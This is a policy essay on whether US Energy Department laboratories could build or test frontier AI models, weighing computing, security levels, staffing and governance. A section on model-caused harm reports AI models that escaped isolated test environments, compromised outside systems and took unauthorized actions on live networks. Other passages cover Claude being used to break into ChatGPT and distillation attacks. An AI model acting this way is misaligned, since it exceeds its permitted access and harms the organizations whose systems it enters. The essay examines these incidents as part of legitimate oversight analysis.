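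A laboratory that wanted to train a frontier model would first need enough computing. A simple formula gives the length of a training run:

time = operations ÷ (chips × speed × utilization)

Operations are the arithmetic steps in the whole run. Speed is the peak number of operations one chip can perform each second, and utilization is the share of that peak it achieves in practice. Chips always fall short of the peak, partly because they wait for data and for one another.

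Suppose a run needs 10^26 operations, and each chip has a peak rate of 10^15 operations a second but averages 40% of that. With 100,000 chips, the run takes 10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. With 10,000 chips, it takes about 290 days.

A run of that size is large enough for a frontier model. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations.

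DOE has machines in the right range. The table uses the laboratories' published chip counts for Frontier and El Capitan, and the plans DOE, Nvidia and Oracle announced in October 2025 for Equinox and Solstice.

| Machine | Laboratory | Chips | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 (planned) | 29 days |
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore | about 44,500 | 65 days |
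| Frontier | Oak Ridge | about 37,900 | 200 days |
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 (planned) | 290 days |

These figures are rough. The calculation accounts for Frontier's older chips, which reach only about 3.8 × 10^14 operations a second. The chips planned for Equinox and Solstice are about twice as fast as the formula assumes, which would halve those machines' times. But every figure assumes that the whole machine does nothing else. El Capitan is used mainly to simulate nuclear weapons, and scientists across the country compete for time on Frontier.

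For comparison, Arcee trained the base version of its largest Trinity model on 2,048 Nvidia chips in 33 days, according to The Decoder. Under the same assumptions about speed and utilization, that training took about 2 × 10^24 operations, one-fortieth as many as the run in the table. Even if the chips were two and a half times as fast, the total would be less than a tenth of that run's.

So a laboratory probably has enough chips for one frontier-sized training run, especially on Solstice. But producing a frontier model takes much more computing than a single run. Developers run many experiments to choose the model's design and training data, and some large runs fail. They also need chips to test the finished model, run it for users and, increasingly, run AI agents that help with the next round of research. Kaplan calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, though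 he credits better algorithms with most of the recent progress.

Anthropic can build a leading model with fewer than 10^26 operations because it has found efficient ways to train, but companies keep many of their best training methods secret. A laboratory without those methods would get a weaker model from the same amount of computing. To match the leading model, it would have to hire people who know the methods, license them from a company, or use far more computing.

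The companies also have much larger sites. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* that Colossus 2, the largest data center operating in September 2026, had 946 megawatts of power for its computers. Solstice's 100,000 chips would probably need 150 to 200 megawatts, about a fifth as much. In 2025, Epoch also estimated that a national AI project with spending on the scale of the Apollo program could build computing capacity that would use about 7.4 gigawatts, roughly 40 times as much as Solstice.

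DOE could not approach that scale with its present budget. Another 100,000 chips would cost $3 billion at $30,000 each, which is a low price for chips of this kind. That is more than six times what the Senate draft allows for all Genesis work at DOE in fiscal 2027.

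## Security, staffing and control: the arguments and the replies

Supporters of a federal AI laboratory argue that it would guard models against theft better than a company would, hire people a government office can't, and answer to the public rather than to investors. Few people argue that it would be cheaper or faster than a company.

### Guarding models against theft

The security argument relies mainly on the top three levels, SL-3 to SL-5, of a five-level scale. RAND (2024) drew up the scale after interviewing 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry.

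| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL-3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | A program to detect insider threats; two independent layers of defense |
| SL-4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four layers |
| SL-5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network cut off from the outside world; protection equivalent to that for Top Secret material; eight layers |

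In December 2026, two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL-3 (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that neither fully meets SL-3 (Mehta 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). In August, Anthropic acknowledged that its defenses would not stop government hackers using advanced techniques. These reports make it hard to believe Lockwood's 2024 argument that the sites where companies train frontier models were at least as secure as classified data centers.

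Companies have reasons to stop short of SL-5. According to Rosen, better security would slow development because companies would have to isolate systems from outside networks and let fewer employees see sensitive information. A company that accepted those delays when its rivals did not would fall behind, while other people would bear much of the harm from a stolen model.

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL-5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. But RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that an SL-5 center for running finished models could be built now with proven technology. The center would have fixed software, few outside connections and tight limits on entry, so RAND recommends it for national security and emergency work. The design does not cover training, when researchers constantly change the software.

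The weapons laboratories already have cleared staff, guarded sites and classified networks, but they would still need new buildings. No existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states, according to an Institute for Progress essay by people who helped write the RAND scale. The essay proposes small pilot sites for running models, followed by full-scale centers costing tens of billions of dollars. The government would own the centers and operate them through partnerships like those at DOE's laboratories. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), written with AI companies and government partners, focuses on buildings, hardware and other items that take years to plan.

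The strongest reply is that the government could help the companies where they are. Defense contractors already do secret work at their own sites under federal inspection. Rosen wants the government to give AI companies classified threat assessments and expert help, and Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies should have to do much more themselves. The companies have started hiring from US intelligence agencies, as Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. RAND's finding that companies need government help is a good argument for providing that help, but it doesn't settle where the models should be.

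RAND's experts also disagreed about how much the top security levels would achieve. Some thought SL-3 was enough to hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Meanwhile, AI is making attackers more capable. In September 2026, participants in a bug-hunting program used Claude to break into ChatGPT, according to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026).

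### The security record of Los Alamos

Los Alamos had Soviet spies on its staff during the war. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British delegation, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was a close copy. Theodore Hall and David Greenglass also passed on secrets. All three were authorized to work there. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, had insisted that scientists be free to discuss one another's work inside the fence. This freedom helped them solve problems quickly but also let a single spy learn a great deal.

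Later failures at Los Alamos involved poor record-keeping more than espionage. In 2000, two hard drives containing nuclear weapons data went missing from a vault and were found weeks later behind a photocopier. In 2004, after the laboratory reported two classified disks missing and a laser injured a student's eye, the director stopped almost all work, some of it for seven months. NNSA put the cost at up to $370 million, about three times the laboratory's own estimate. Investigators concluded that the missing disks had never existed. An AI laboratory that stopped most of its work for months would fall far behind.

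This record shows that insiders remain a serious risk even with guards and clearances. It doesn't show that companies would have done better, because the weapons laboratories have faced determined foreign spies for 80 years and the public knows more about their failures than about those of private firms.

That risk is greater for know-how than for weights, because a company can keep weights on a few servers but researchers carry training methods in their heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that a rival would want those methods because better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The paper's highest level of protection requires cleared staff, travel restrictions, no remote work and on-site housing. It also bars anyone from working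 in more than one of the most sensitive areas. This is stricter than Oppenheimer's rule and awkward for AI researchers, who often need to combine ideas from several areas.

A testing center would have fewer of these secrets to protect, because it could examine a model without knowing exactly how the company trained it. But weights can reveal some of the training methods. A center that held several companies' models would also be an especially attractive target.

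Partnerships with companies also give spies new ways to reach laboratories' data. Los Alamos already runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer, according to *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The classified weapons systems are on closed networks, but much of the related research is done on less protected ones. When laboratories share data with companies and universities, a spy can target the partner with the weakest security instead of the laboratory itself.

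A secure site also can't stop outsiders from copying the abilities of a model that its owner sells to the public. In a joint advisory of September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accuse six Chinese companies of copying American models' abilities by collecting their answers to millions of requests. This technique, called distillation, doesn't require stealing the weights. A government model kept inside its laboratory would be safe from such campaigns, but the public couldn't use it.

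### Harm done by the model itself

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. The company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure how well they could hack. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems. They also compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had instructed them to target it.

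Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and reported three cases in which Claude had entered the real systems of outside organizations, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Its testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. According to a later Anthropic post, the models also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards built into its released models, which is standard for such tests.

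A government tester, the UK AI Security Institute, also had an incident, which public ownership did not prevent. The institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, and the model took unauthorized actions on live systems, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Guards and security clearances keep outsiders away from a model, but they do little to restrain the model itself. An air gap would help with both problems, because a configuration error could no longer put a model on the internet. But the model could still interfere with other machines on the isolated network, and at a weapons laboratory those machines might hold nuclear secrets. Like a company, a laboratory would need to separate its AI tests from its other classified work, limit what each model could do and watch it closely.

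A federal testing center could help investigate incidents like these. Anthropic has given METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to test transcripts and employees for an independent investigation. The first agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree. A federal center could keep a permanent team for such investigations, though it would still need the company's consent or a law requiring access.

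### Paying and hiring researchers

In 2025 the federal salary cap was $195,200 for most government workers, but it does not apply to contractors' employees. Senior researchers at AI companies earn at least five times the cap, or about $980,000 a year, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A new PhD who earns twice the cap makes about $390,000.

The contractor may set any salary, but federal law limits how much of any one employee's pay the government will reimburse. The limit was $646,000 in 2024, so a federal center could match the Federation's figure for new PhDs but not its figure for senior researchers, unless the agency head granted one of the narrow exceptions the law allows for scientists and engineers whose skills an agency needs.

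Money is a smaller obstacle to testing frontier models than to building them. Twenty senior researchers at industry pay would cost about $20 million a year. A testing laboratory with a budget of $130 million could afford them, while one with a few tens of millions would have little left for other staff. A laboratory that wanted to build a frontier model would need many more such researchers, as well as the computing power for their work.

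A nonprofit laboratory also has no shares to offer, and shares in a growing AI company can be worth more than the salary. Researchers who already own shares in a company would have a conflict of interest if they tested its models or its rivals' models. They would have to sell the shares or stay out of those tests.

The Federation replies that a laboratory can offer researchers freedom. It argues that many leading industry researchers have sought university jobs at much lower pay because companies limit what they can study and publish. This argument is reasonable for open research on how models behave, but much weaker for work at SL-5, where researchers would face publication reviews and travel restrictions and might have to live on site. A center could reduce this problem by keeping most of its research open and giving only a small cleared team access to companies' weights.

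Lockwood, who worked at a DOE computing center before joining Microsoft, believes in the public mission but doubts that it can make up for lower pay. He dismisses the idea of "more affordable mission-driven staff" in AI as absurd. He argues that top researchers also want a workplace that rewards strong performance, and that slow decisions drive them away. Unstable budgets make this worse. Lockwood's employer, a contractor, kept paying him when Congress failed to pass a budget, but he notes that expensive computers can sit idle during such a lapse.

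Lockwood objects mainly to government attempts to compete with the leading companies. In his undated notes on government AI, he still sees a public role in AI safety, security and science, and he suggests that agencies plan for constant turnover and offer sabbaticals and joint appointments. That could work well for a testing center, where people who had recently worked at AI companies would know what to look for. The center would need rules to keep them from judging their former employers or going easy on a company they hoped to join.

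Clearance requirements further reduce the number of researchers the laboratories could hire. With rare exceptions, only US citizens can get access to classified information. In the defense act for fiscal 2025, Congress also restricted visits to the weapons laboratories by citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. MacroPolo, a think tank, estimated that in 2022 about 38% of top AI researchers at US institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than the share who had earned it in the US. Some of those educated in China have since become citizens, but many could not work on a classified project. Wartime Los Alamos was more flexible. It relied heavily on foreign-born scientists, and it admitted Fuchs because it accepted British assurances about the British delegation.

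AI that does AI research could make staffing less of a problem. If leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic are right that AI will fully automate this work by 2028, a laboratory could need far fewer expert researchers. It would instead need access to the best models, which the companies would own, and enough chips to run many copies of them. The companies have a large lead in both models and computing. A testing center would also have to be careful about using a company's model to judge that same model.

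### Who decides what the laboratory does

The usual advice is for a sponsor to set a laboratory's goals and leave the methods to its staff. The Federation quotes a study by the Institute for Defense Analyses in which a panel of experts called these "the what" and "the how." The Federation's example is the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology runs for NASA. After the National Academies recommended a mission to bring back samples from Mars, NASA decided to send a new rover, Perseverance, and assigned the laboratory to build and operate it.

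This division suits AI testing. A sponsor could ask whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and the laboratory could design the tests without pressure to reach a particular answer. The division suits building frontier models less well, because the choice of method can itself create the danger. A sponsor would give up most of its control if it left the laboratory to decide, as technical matters, how far to scale up training or how much freedom to give a model. The sponsor would need its own experts and a right to stop the work.

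Critics have faulted DOE for supervising its contractors both too loosely and too closely. The Government Accountability Office put the department's contract management on its first list of high-risk federal programs in 1990, and parts of it, including work at NNSA, were still on the list in 2025. The office has repeatedly found weak oversight of contractors and large cost overruns. But in 2013 three think tanks that rarely agree, the Center for American Progress, the Heritage Foundation and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, argued in *Turning the Page* that DOE micromanaged its laboratories. They wanted the department to specify results and hold contractors responsible for achieving them.

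Both complaints can be true. An agency can require approval for small purchases and still fail to notice that a billion-dollar project is in trouble. More rules would not fix this in an AI laboratory if the officials applying them couldn't judge the research.

Even good oversight does not settle whether the government should control the most powerful AI systems. The Vanderbilt paper on public AI argued that if such systems prove dangerous, public employees, who answer to the public, should be the first to encounter them, rather than company staff with mainly economic motives. It also predicted that profit would push companies to release models before testing them properly. Bruce Schneier, one of the two advocates of nationalizing OpenAI and Anthropic, has long argued for public models as an alternative to corporate ones. Lockwood shares that ideal but considers it impractical.

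Supporters of public development have a point about incentives. A public laboratory wouldn't have to release a model to satisfy investors, and it could spend money on safety research that no customer would pay for. But governments also have motives for moving too fast, including military advantage and a president's wish to announce a success. Public accountability also depends on people knowing what a laboratory is doing, and in a classified project the only outsiders who know might be a few members of Congress and their staff.

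Critics worry more about what a government could do with such a system. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute warned in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues around AI and Robotics* (2023) that sweeping government control of AI could itself threaten liberty. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Lawfare, 2025) that AI could give a president much tighter control of the executive branch by doing work that now depends on many officials.

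Automating research could remove a check on misuse. People who want to misuse a laboratory's work currently need its staff to cooperate, and some may refuse. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested a Pentagon contract to analyze drone video with AI, and Google let the contract expire. Staff refusal has been a weaker check in secret projects. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944, after learning that Germany had given up on building a bomb, and almost nobody followed him. If AI systems did most of the work, few employees would be left to object. Developers could train the systems to refuse illegal orders, but whoever controlled the training could remove that refusal.

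Companies could abuse the same power, and they too would have fewer and fewer employees. Keeping development separate from government lets companies and the government expose or resist each other's abuses. Nationalization would remove that check, while a testing center would strengthen it by letting the government understand the companies' systems without owning them.

A government project could also make the race with China more dangerous. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that China would respond if the US were building a system that could secure lasting American dominance. China might steal the system, sabotage the project or even attack its data centers, which are too large to hide. A company close to building such a system would cause the same fear, but an official crash program would make American intentions harder to deny.

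Putting that program at a weapons laboratory would add another risk. CSIS points out that if spies broke in to steal commercial AI secrets, the US could mistake the intrusion for preparation to attack its nuclear systems and respond far more forcefully. The threat of such a response might make spies more cautious, but it also means a theft could start a much larger crisis. That risk is a good reason to keep frontier models away from the networks that support nuclear weapons, even if the same department runs both.
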